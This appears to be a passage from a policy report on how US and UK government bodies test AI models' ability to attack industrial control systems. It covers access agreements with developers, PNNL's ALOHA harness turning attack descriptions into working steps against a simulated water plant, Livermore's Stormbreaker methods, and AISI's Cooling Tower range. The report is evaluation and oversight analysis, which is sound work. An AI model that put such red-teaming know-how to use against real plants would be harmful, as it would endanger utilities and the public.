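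The statute restricts what the government can disclose, but it doesn't give either side a general right to publish. The laboratory can't disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from the company, and this ban has no time limit. For up to five years, the government may also protect information the project produces from disclosure, including under the Freedom of Information Act. This applies only to information that would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from the company.

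Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the five years to as many as 30 if it decides that the information, for example about nuclear technology, could reasonably need longer protection to reach the market.

In the Northfield example, the laboratory could publish the score of 12 successes in 20 attempts because no CRADA applied. If a developer had instead lent an unreleased model under a CRADA, the laboratory would have to keep the model's design secret indefinitely. The developer could reasonably argue that the score was also confidential business information, since it would show rivals what the model could do. That argument would be much weaker after the model's release, when rivals could run their own tests.

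Even if the score qualified, the government could choose not to protect it. If the government used the full five years, a score from June 2026 could stay secret until June 2031, when people could learn little from it about the models then on sale.

The clause is less suited to protecting a method of attacking Northfield's relays. Congress wrote it to protect information with commercial value, and the 30-year extension depends on how long a product takes to reach the market. A laboratory with a dangerous attack method would probably do better to rely on classification or on the laws that protect infrastructure information.

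CAISI has worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The two announced the agreement in February 2025, and their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later (Alder, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). It has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that models wouldn't have seen them before the test.

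Scale ran about 30 models through DualChem and announced the overall findings itself. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. CAISI had by then stopped publishing its own research, but Scale's announcement shows that a CRADA doesn't necessarily prevent the private partner from releasing results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. Control systems would be an obvious candidate, although a set of questions wouldn't replace tests on a model plant.

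### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On 29 August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

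On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST didn't say which terms had changed. One guess is that the changes concerned the subjects of the tests more than the terms of access, because the directives emphasised risks such as hacking and chemical weapons.

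The 2026 announcement gave more practical detail than the one in 2024. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. In tests on infrastructure, a classified setting could let officials use attack methods or details about plants that they couldn't show to a developer's ordinary staff. NIST described weakening or removing safeguards for these tests as common practice, so it isn't clear whether any agreement requires it.

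NIST's total of more than 40 completed evaluations seems to include tests done both before and after models were released, so it doesn't show how often CAISI got early access. NIST didn't list the models or give the number of hacking tests, and the announcement doesn't indicate that any of the tests used industrial equipment.

NIST called the 2026 documents simply "agreements", which leaves their legal form unclear. The government and the companies seem to have published only announcements of the CAISI agreements, not the full texts, and no copy released under the Freedom of Information Act seems to be in circulation.

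White House officials told CAISI to remove the 2026 announcement, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. The text is still available on a press-release service, and CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. President Trump's June order added a separate voluntary framework with a 30-day access window, and the White House had finished the framework by August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

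### AISI's agreement with Microsoft

AISI also relies on developers for early access. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced an agreement with AISI alongside its CAISI agreement in May 2026. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the agreements would cover tests of the company's most advanced models and their safeguards. Testing both would show what a model can do without safeguards and what the public could get from it with them in place.

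AISI published its scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that results from early-access testing can be made public. It is unclear from the institute's publications whether Anthropic could have objected or whether AISI agreed to leave anything out.

### DOE's Genesis Mission memoranda

DOE's agreements with AI companies have a different purpose. They support the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up research using AI and the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. On 18 December 2025, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) named the organizations that had signed memoranda, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All five developers with CAISI agreements therefore also had agreements with DOE, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google.

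DOE named its partners but did not publish the terms of their memoranda. The terms evidently vary, because the start-up Radical AI went "back and forth" to customise its memorandum, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) gives the clearest account of a memorandum. OpenAI's sets up a framework for sharing information and coordinating work, and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Anthropic described a multi-year partnership covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, which could affect work at all 17 national laboratories.

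The memoranda bring both companies' models into institutions that have the equipment to test them in attacks on a copy of a power station, though neither company's announcement mentions such a test. OpenAI had already put reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers from the nuclear weapons laboratories can use them. An engineer who wants to test a model against a control system has less to arrange if the model is already on a government computer.

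Reflection AI, which makes models that users can modify, signed its own memorandum in May 2026, as Hansen reported in *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*. According to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), DOE will be able to customise the company's models for its own data, and Reflection will use DOE's computing power.

In February 2026 DOE launched a consortium to organise these partnerships, with working groups on subjects such as checking models and sharing data (FedScoop, *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*). By July its members had committed more than $800 million in support, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). In October companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*,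 2026).

### The access terms compared

The table lists the terms that the parties or reporters have made public. "Not stated" means the term is missing from these accounts, though the agreement may include it. The table omits Microsoft's agreement with AISI because so little is known about its terms.

| Term | CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | CAISI with five developers, 2026 | DOE with OpenAI, 2025 | DOE with Reflection AI, 2026 |
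|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of tests | Before and after release | Before and after release | No tests specified | No tests specified |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Developers often reduce or remove them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Weights or interface | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but other OpenAI models already run at Los Alamos | Models that DOE can customise |
| Classified premises | Not stated | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
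| Right to publish | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Right to withdraw | Not stated | Not stated, but participation is voluntary | Not stated | Not stated |

The missing terms could make a large difference to a test. For instance, the announcements would fit an agreement that lets the developer veto publication, in which case the public may hear only about results that suit the developer. They would also fit one that gives the developer only a month to check a draft for trade secrets, which would leave the laboratory much freer to publish.

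### What each side exposes

Whether testers get a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or only an interface also affects who has to trust whom. Testers who use an interface usually send their prompts to computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. In the Northfield test, those prompts could reveal parts of the utility's protected diagram. A laboratory that has the weights can run the model on its own machines and keep the diagram there, but the developer then has to trust the laboratory with the weights, which are extremely valuable.

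A technical solution may eventually reduce this problem. In March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Jane Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). These methods might let testers run protected questions without showing them to the developer. They would be useful for power grids only if they also worked for long attacks, in which the model keeps receiving new information from the target.

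The laboratories risk losing more than test questions. According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an essay by Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Washington think tank, they hold decades of scientific data and can use supercomputers to simulate nuclear reactions, energy systems and weapons effects. AI companies want this kind of material because they are running short of good training data.

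Wentz argues that when developers and government laboratories share research systems, spies have more places to attack. Nuclear weapons systems run on isolated networks, but much of the related research doesn't. Someone trying to steal a company's model from a shared research system might also find information about nuclear work. The US government could then mistake commercial theft for preparation for an attack on its nuclear systems, and respond more forcefully than it would to theft.

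A spy may be able to steal a laboratory's data from a company that shares it, without breaking into the laboratory. Wentz points to Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take data from valuable targets. If a laboratory shares data with ten companies, the one with the worst security may determine how safe the data is.

He doesn't cite a case in which spies used an AI partnership to break into a national laboratory. His argument is about scientific research, but it applies at least as well to tests of models that carry out attacks. Transcripts of those tests can contain working attacks on real types of equipment, sorted by whether they succeeded. A developer might want the transcripts to improve its safeguards, and the laboratory would have to consider whether the developer could protect them.

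### Whether voluntary access makes testers dependent

Testers who need a company's permission have a reason to stay on good terms with it. If CAISI embarrassed a developer, the developer could supply its next model late or not at all. To avoid this without falsifying a score, CAISI could choose an easier test or agree to delay a report until customers had moved on to another model. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out, so it would struggle to insist on better terms.

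CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3, whose developers are not its partners. It might focus on such companies if it were being lenient toward its partners, but the AI Action Plan specifically told it to examine adversaries' systems. Its choice of subjects is therefore weak evidence of pressure from American developers.

AISI's record is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because AISI also needs developers' cooperation and still published Mythos Preview's scores. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a high hacking score also advertises a model's general ability. Reports of failed safeguards would be better evidence of independence, because a company gains much less from them.

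Developers can reasonably argue that early access depends on confidentiality. An unreleased model is a commercial secret, and a version without safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked. If every early test led to immediate publication, companies might wait until release day to hand over their models. The government would then lose the time it needs to warn utilities about a weakness the model can exploit.

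This is a good reason to keep a success rate secret until release, but not once rivals can test the model themselves. Before release, anonymous summaries like Idaho's would protect developers less than secrecy does, because with only five developers, readers could often guess which model a result described.

The developers have also publicly supported CAISI. In 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told TechRepublic that the company strongly supported the institute's mission (*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In June 2026, when CAISI's future was in doubt, OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities and discussed its importance with administration officials, according to Hindustan Times.

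This support may well be sincere, but it is also in the company's interest. In May the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release. The order it issued in June set up a voluntary process, but analysts thought this could still affect companies' plans if security officials judged a model risky. Developers probably prefer a civilian centre that tests by agreement and gives them feedback, so their support doesn't show whether CAISI's tests are demanding.

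The clearest known interference with CAISI's publications came from the government. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources attributed the halt in public reports to administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, while OpenAI was trying to preserve the centre's role. By November officials had also asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026).

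Developers depend on the government too. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. The next month the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. He had given up shares in the company to take the job. Anthropic was one of the two companies that renegotiated with CAISI, and it may have felt unable to refuse.

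Money could become a bigger problem at DOE's laboratories. The Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion in tools and credits is about 240 times CAISI's annual budget, and part of it comes from companies whose models the laboratories might test. The support is for scientific research, but a laboratory director who needs a company's computing credits for fusion research might hesitate to publish an alarming result about that company's model. There is no public evidence that the support has influenced a security test.

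Agreements could reduce this dependence without making early access compulsory. They could allow testers to publish a success rate when the model goes on sale, after the developer has had a fixed period to object to the disclosure of specific trade secrets. Testers could also buy the released model and repeat the main tests, which would show whether the developer had supplied a weaker version earlier. But this can't replace early access, because by then attackers can buy the model too.

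## The US energy laboratories' own AI tests, 2024 to 2026

The Energy Department's laboratories have copies of plants that an attacker might target, and several also have models from the leading AI companies. At least seven laboratories have described work on AI and energy systems since 2024. Most of it concerns models that a utility might install to spot intruders or help run the grid. Only Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) seems to have published an account of a commercial model attacking a copy of a plant. That account includes an estimate of the time saved but no success rate.

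### An attack rebuilt from a written description

After a cyber attack, defenders usually get a document explaining what happened. To check whether new protection would stop the same attack, someone has to turn it back into working commands, which can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) introduced ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), a tool that automates most of this work. Loc Truong, who leads the project, received funding in late 2024 and had a prototype in early 2025, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries* (2026). The laboratory funded the project through its own investment in generative AI.

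Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense* (2026) describes how the tool works:

1. A security analyst describes an attack in plain English.
2. Claude expands the description into a sequence of steps that a computer can run.
3. Caldera, free attack-simulation software from the nonprofit MITRE, runs the steps on an isolated test network.
4. ALOHA checks whether each step had its intended effect and tries something else if it didn't.
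5. The analyst changes the defences and runs the attack again.

The fourth step matters most in a long attack. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, each of which works 99% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, it succeeds about 37% of the time. If the program can retry each failed step once, with the same odds, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time. PNNL hasn't published the real odds. In a demonstration for IT Brew, Truong asked ALOHA for the network address of a Linux computer. The first command failed, so ALOHA used a different command to get the address.

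In summer 2025, the researchers used a scaffold called ALOHA to have Claude Sonnet 4 attack a simulated water treatment plant. The plant is part of the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, a group of test platforms that PNNL and another national laboratory manage for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps. One of its aims was to turn an ordinary user's account into a privileged one, Truong told SIGNAL Media (*AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*). When a network fault stopped ALOHA from downloading a program the team had prepared for this, it gained the privileges without the program. This seems to be the episode that Anthropic cited as an example of Claude's resourcefulness.

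### What the three hours measured

Anthropic says reconstructing the attack took three hours instead of weeks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory says "defending against" the attack took three hours, but compares this with the weeks that reconstruction usually takes. Anthropic's version is probably right, because both of its figures are for reconstruction.

Truong said that a small action might take ALOHA a millisecond and a person several minutes. But at five minutes a step, a person could carry out 100 steps in a little over eight hours, so most of the weeks must be spent working out the steps and fixing errors. A language model could plausibly make that work much faster, though the time saved would depend on how good the written description was and how many tools the team had already built. The three hours presumably don't include the time PNNL spent building ALOHA.

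Neither organisation reports a timed comparison with people. The closest comparison comes from Kristopher Willis, the project's cybersecurity researcher. He recalled to SIGNAL Media that a person had needed 20 to 30 days to rebuild and check the techniques in a leaked manual from the Conti ransomware group, and said ALOHA could do so in about an hour. That was a different attack, and he didn't describe the person's skills. A fair test would give the same attack report to two similar teams, one with ALOHA and the other with Caldera alone, which would also show how much Claude contributed.

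Neither Anthropic nor PNNL gives the number of runs, the success rate or how often a person had to step in. Anthropic refers to "one of the runs", so there was more than one. PNNL mentions a test in which ALOHA generated a million tokens, but doesn't say whether it was the water-plant test. The highest limit AISI has set on its cyber ranges is 100 million tokens.

The largest gap in the published details is whether the attack affected the simulated water. The details are about Windows accounts, not pumps or chlorine. With more than 100 steps, the attack may well have reached the water plant's controllers, but neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports that it did.

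The attack wasn't novel either, because ALOHA started from a description of it. The experiment is evidence that a model can help turn a written account into a working attack, which is worrying because security companies publish many such accounts. It isn't evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 could have planned an attack on a water plant by itself. Anthropic has since released more capable models, but PNNL hasn't published a repeat of the test with any of them.

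Willis said ALOHA would let "a single IT person" do work that now needs a specialist team. If he is right, a single criminal could do that work too, and IT Brew reported that the team has to consider how to prevent misuse. Truong would like to release the code publicly, but Willis was more reluctant to predict a release. Nobody has published a test of whether a beginner can use ALOHA, so both claims about what one person could do with it rest on its developers' judgement.

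### AI-FORTS and its budget

PNNL paid for ALOHA from its own funds. CESER pays for much of the other laboratories' work through AI-FORTS, a programme whose three aims concern AI used for attack, AI used for defence, and AI as a target. ExecutiveGov dates the programme to 2024, but the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) still described it as something CESER would develop.

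That budget request described the aims slightly differently, as securing the energy sector "for AI", "with AI" and "from AI". It also said AI-FORTS would "characterize and counter AI-enabled offensive cyber capabilities", which is the part closest to testing a model as an attacker. The request also mentioned a dedicated AI testbed about ten months before Mjölnir appeared.

CESER's AI funding fell from $33.5 million in fiscal year 2025 to $25.5 million in 2026, and the department requested $17.8 million for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The request is 47% below the 2025 level, although the same document describes AI-FORTS funding for 2027 as "slightly" lower than in 2025. The department plans to increase work against adversaries' use of AI and keep investing in the testbed, so other work would presumably have to shrink.

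MeriTalk reported that the 2027 proposal would cut CESER's total budget by 16% and shift research from traditional cybersecurity towards AI. But the figures show that spending on AI would fall by 30% in the same year. The two documents may count different things as AI.

### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

Mjölnir, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has offered since April 2026, lets a utility attack its own AI model. The utility can measure misbehaviour, leaks and how likely the model is to keep working when something fails. It can also compare models, for instance by feeding altered weather data to two programs that forecast electricity demand and seeing which one's forecasts hold up better and by how much. DOE describes the measurements but gives no scores.

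Stormbreaker, the extension for language models and agents, followed in July. DOE argues that an ordinary benchmark, which gives different models the same fixed set of tasks, varies only the model, although the result also depends on the system's instructions, the user's prompts, any guidance on how to do the job, the available tools and the target. Stormbreaker includes two methods: configuration transfer, which changes these components, and limit discovery, which finds a model's limits.

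Configuration transfer means changing one or more components in a controlled way and measuring the effect. In an invented example, a model opened the circuit breakers in 12 of 20 attempts on a copy of Northfield Electric's substation. The testers then keep the same model and change one other thing at a time.

| Change | Attempts that open the breakers |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 20 |
| Remove a ready-made tool for sending commands to relays | 4 of 20 |
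| Add a written guide to substations | 14 of 20 |
| Use another manufacturer's relays | 11 of 20 |

Removing the tool makes a large difference, one that would appear only about 2% of the time if the tool had no effect. The differences made by the guide and the new relays are small enough to be due to chance. Northfield would learn that the model relied on the tool, and would next need to find out who else could write one.

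Changing one component at a time can miss the effects of combinations. The guide adds little when the model has the tool, but it might help a lot without the tool, because the model could use the guide to write its own commands. To find out, the testers would have to give the model the guide without the tool. A newer model might not need either the guide or the tool.

Limit discovery means making a task harder until the model fails. The testers return to the original set-up, which had a firewall between the office and control networks. They first remove the firewall to make the task easier, then restore it and add defences one by one.

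| Level | Defences | Attempts that open the breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No barrier between the office and control networks | 19 of 20 |
| 2 | A firewall between the networks | 12 of 20 |
| 3 | Also an operator who cuts off suspicious connections | 3 of 20 |
| 4 | Also relays that reject commands without a valid digital signature | 0 of 20 |

The model does much worse when somebody is watching the network, so Northfield may decide to hire night staff before it replaces its relays. The model failed all 20 attempts at level 4, but that doesn't show the relays are safe, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. It might also get further with more time or better tools.

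This method should stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark because Livermore could add a fifth level. A fixed benchmark's scores no longer distinguish between new models once they all solve every task. Livermore's results would also be fairly safe to publish. Knowing that a model usually fails at level 3 could help a utility but would be of little use to an attacker without the commands the model ran.

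In its announcement, DOE didn't include any results from Stormbreaker or name the models Livermore has tested. Utilities, equipment makers and other organisations can ask CESER for a demonstration.

Public benchmarks show that testers can be more open than this. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has 41 public families of tasks that test engineering rather than attack skills. A program creates further test cases from a secret starting number, so anyone can inspect the program, but developers can't train their models on the answers. The benchmark recalculates the physics of each solution and ignores the agent's explanation, which might be fluent but wrong. *CritBench* (2026) covers security tasks in digital substations, and its appendix prints the agent's instructions. Livermore could similarly publish Stormbreaker's method and scores without releasing its hardest attack scenarios.

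### Sandia's AI projects

Sandia National Laboratories is planning tests on a larger scale. Its *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, from August 2026, describes four projects with AI-FORTS funding. One of them, STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems), will build AI into emulated energy systems, simulate attacks on them, and run enough experiments to estimate both the damage and the uncertainty. PNNL's published accounts lack this kind of statistical detail.

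STAISYS is mainly about whether a utility's AI can withstand an attack. Sandia also plans to develop "AI kill chains" (a kill chain is the stages of an attack), but doesn't say whether AI would carry out these attacks or be their target. The announcement describes goals but reports no results.

The other three projects use AI for defence. One would choose responses to an attack and could carry them out itself. Another would explain to staff why an alarm had gone off. The third builds on an earlier project, C2E2, which has published figures.

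C2E2 tries to detect and locate attacks on the grid. Georgios Fragkos, who leads the team, spent two months preparing data for a conventional machine-learning system, which then detected threats with 85% accuracy. When his team had a language model prepare the data instead, the work took a couple of hours and accuracy rose to 95%, according to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026). A paper on the findings won an award at an engineering workshop in October 2025.

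These results are promising, but even an accurate detector may make too many mistakes for a utility to use it. A detector that makes one judgement a minute and is wrong 5% of the time makes 72 mistakes a day. If most of those are false alarms, staff may start to ignore it. Fragkos said that the language model's errors were "still a big question mark", and as of July 2026 he had not yet tested the system with a utility.

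### Idaho, Oak Ridge and other laboratories

Idaho National Laboratory, which tested Siemens's control system in 2008, now has a programme to test AI that helps run the grid, called Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR). In *TAIGR*, on the laboratory's website, Huffman (2025) warns that such a system could recommend something plausible but wrong, or that an attacker could manipulate its data. At a workshop in 2025, many suppliers admitted that they had no systematic way to judge these risks. Idaho and its industry partners then started a project called AMARANTH, with money from DOE's Grid Deployment Office.

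Participation in TAIGR is voluntary. Idaho National Laboratory promised a "transparent methodology" that outside experts would vet, but that doesn't necessarily commit it to publishing results, and it doesn't seem to have published any TAIGR scores. Under the National SCADA Test Bed, the laboratory was also open about its general approach but not about individual products.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research has a tool called Lantern for studying attacks on AI models. The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that another tool, Photon, would help evaluate large numbers of models. He wanted to shorten assessments that take people months, because an agency may need to install a system within weeks. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has a cyber range where specialists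 can attack AI models, and is working with Cornell Tech on a standard procedure for such tests, according to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*.

Argonne National Laboratory has published results for named models, but not on security. Its GridMind system lets grid operators ask for engineering calculations in ordinary language. *GridMind* (2025) describes tests of several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on standard model grids with 14 to 300 connection points. The models took different amounts of time but produced solutions of similar quality, as expected, because they passed the calculations to conventional engineering software.

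### Attacker, defender or target

In the table, "attacker" means the AI carries out an attack, "defender" means it helps stop one, and "target" means testers attack the AI or check how it fails. GridMind doesn't fit any of these roles.

| Programme | Laboratory | Role of the AI | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Pacific Northwest | Attacker, to improve defences | Estimate of time saved |
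| Stormbreaker | Livermore | Attacker or defender | Description of methods |
| Mjölnir | Livermore | Target | List of measurements |
| STAISYS | Sandia | Mainly target | Goals |
| C2E2 | Sandia | Defender | Accuracy and preparation time |
| TAIGR and AMARANTH | Idaho | Target | Plans and approach |
| Lantern and Photon | Oak Ridge | Target | Description of purpose |
| AI tests on the cyber range | Rockies | Target | Description of facilities |
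| GridMind | Argonne | Operator's assistant | Results for named models |

Some scores are public, but none of these programmes seems to have published how often an AI model succeeds in attacking a plant or a grid. Axios suggested that when a national laboratory reveals a project, the government has probably made more progress than it is showing. Much of the laboratories' work is secret, so this is plausible, but Axios offered no evidence of a hidden test. Stormbreaker and STAISYS are also new, so their teams may not yet have results worth publishing.

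### What a laboratory can test that a company can't

Anthropic wrote that neither it nor PNNL could have done the water-plant experiment alone. Anyone can buy the controllers, and Ralph Langner had enough Siemens equipment in his office to study Stuxnet. A working industrial process for the controllers to run is much harder for a company to get, as are engineers who know which changes would damage it. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, so its researchers can check on real lines whether a command does what a simulation predicts.

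The laboratories can also use information that a company may never see. The Department of Energy says its CyTRICS programme, on which Idaho modelled TAIGR, uses classified threat intelligence when it tests industrial equipment. A utility can share protected drawings with a laboratory under the PCII or CEII rules. In principle, a laboratory could therefore test whether a model can repeat a foreign government's methods on an accurate copy of a particular substation. Developers have other advantages, including the newest models and more computing power, so the two sides need each other.

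### What a simulated plant leaves out

*SCEPTRE*, which describes Sandia's emulation system, argues that a useful copy has to include both the computers and the physical process, since a failure in one can spread to the other.

Even a good simulation includes only what its builders thought to model. In the Aurora test, Idaho National Laboratory wrecked the coupling between a real engine and generator. A simulation would have shown that damage only if someone had modelled the forces on the coupling. Simulations can also miss communication problems, such as late messages. Sandia Lab News reported that Sandia engineers gave this as a reason for connecting a controller to real equipment before trying it at a wind-research site and on a small local grid in Texas.

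A real plant also develops quirks over the years that a simulation may lack, such as a valve that sticks, a controller that no longer matches the drawings, or a forgotten modem that still accepts calls. Some of these would defeat an attack that worked in the laboratory, while the modem might let an attacker in. A simulated plant can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. It also lacks operators who notice a strange reading and phone a colleague, unless the testers add them.

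*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, gives a real case for comparison. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations, including a city's water and drainage utility. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker used AI to identify the utility's control environment and tried to get in, but every attempt failed, and the attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system.

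The Mexican case involved only one attacker and one utility, so it doesn't show that water plants are safe. But that attacker had to find the control system and work out how to reach it, whereas PNNL's researchers knew their plant, had prepared attack tools, and could retry after a failure. PNNL could make its test more like the Mexican case by withholding the prepared tools and the written description of the attack, and by having staff respond to alarms while the model works.

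## The United Kingdom's tests on simulated industrial plant, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the US energy laboratories, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published one figure for how often an AI model succeeds in attacking a copy of a plant. In May 2026 it reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no defenders. AISI doesn't seem to have released an industrial result for any newer model, although it still publishes scores for attacks on office networks.

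### AISI, the NCSC and LASR

AISI measures what AI models can do. It says it studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, in work that covered chemistry and biology as well as hacking. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turns AISI's findings into advice.

AISI built its harder cyber ranges in consultation with the NCSC, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. The NCSC and the science department also run the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes that centre's work on using advanced models to defend government systems, which is separate from testing how well they attack.

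A cabinet minister announced a newer body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR (2024)). Security World Market called the funding model "catalytic", meaning that the government's money was supposed to attract more from industry. LASR's *Open Call for Sponsorship* gave companies until the end of March 2025 to respond.

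LASR is a partnership whose government members include the Foreign Office, the science department, GCHQ, the NCSC and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AISI is also a partner, along with the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that works with technology start-ups.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes LASR's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI", which covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. At the launch, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* said that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. Their stated remits do overlap, but LASR's public material is mostly about aims, training and research topics. The University of Oxford, for example, says it is studying AI supply chains and how ready countries are for AI security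 problems.

Of the three bodies, only AISI has public industrial results. Neither LASR nor the NCSC appears to have published a test of an AI model against industrial equipment, though LASR's output is hard to count because research it funds may come out under a university's name.

### From chat questions to Cooling Tower

AISI started in 2023 by asking chatbots questions about hacking, then moved to capture-the-flag exercises, which models soon began to solve. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* put the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9% in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

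AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI couldn't use these tasks to measure how much better the next model was.

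AISI's cyber ranges are harder. In early 2026 it published results for seven models on the first two. One of these, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. (Real cooling towers remove waste heat at power stations and large factories.) The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to get through ordinary IT systems to reach the control system, like the intruder working down the Purdue Model from the office.

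A run counts as a completion only if the model finishes every step within the limit of 100 million tokens.

Cooling Tower, an industrial range with seven steps, was harder for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 than The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range. Both models finished The Last Ones in some attempts before either had finished Cooling Tower. The number of steps is a poor guide to how hard a range is, because steps can differ greatly in difficulty.

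### Two failures before the control system

Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower when AISI first reported on it in April 2026. It got stuck in the IT sections, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

GPT-5.5 failed soon afterwards. The Decoder reported that it, too, got stuck on the IT steps that come before the control system. No model had completed the range at that point, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

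These failures were reassuring about the whole attack but gave almost no information about the industrial part. Suppose one model gets through the IT sections in 4 of 10 attempts and then takes over the control system in 3 of those 4. Another gets through the IT sections every time but takes over the control system in only 3 of 10 attempts. Both complete the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but the first model is a much greater concern for a utility, because someone who already has access to the control network, such as a contractor with a stolen laptop, could skip the IT sections.

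AISI could separate the two skills by running the range a second time with the model starting next to the controllers. Idaho National Laboratory's testers often started on the control network when they attacked vendors' products in the 2000s. Separate scores would be more useful to plant owners than one score for the whole attack, and publishing them wouldn't reveal how to do either part.

### Three completions in ten

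In May 2026, UK AISI reported that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

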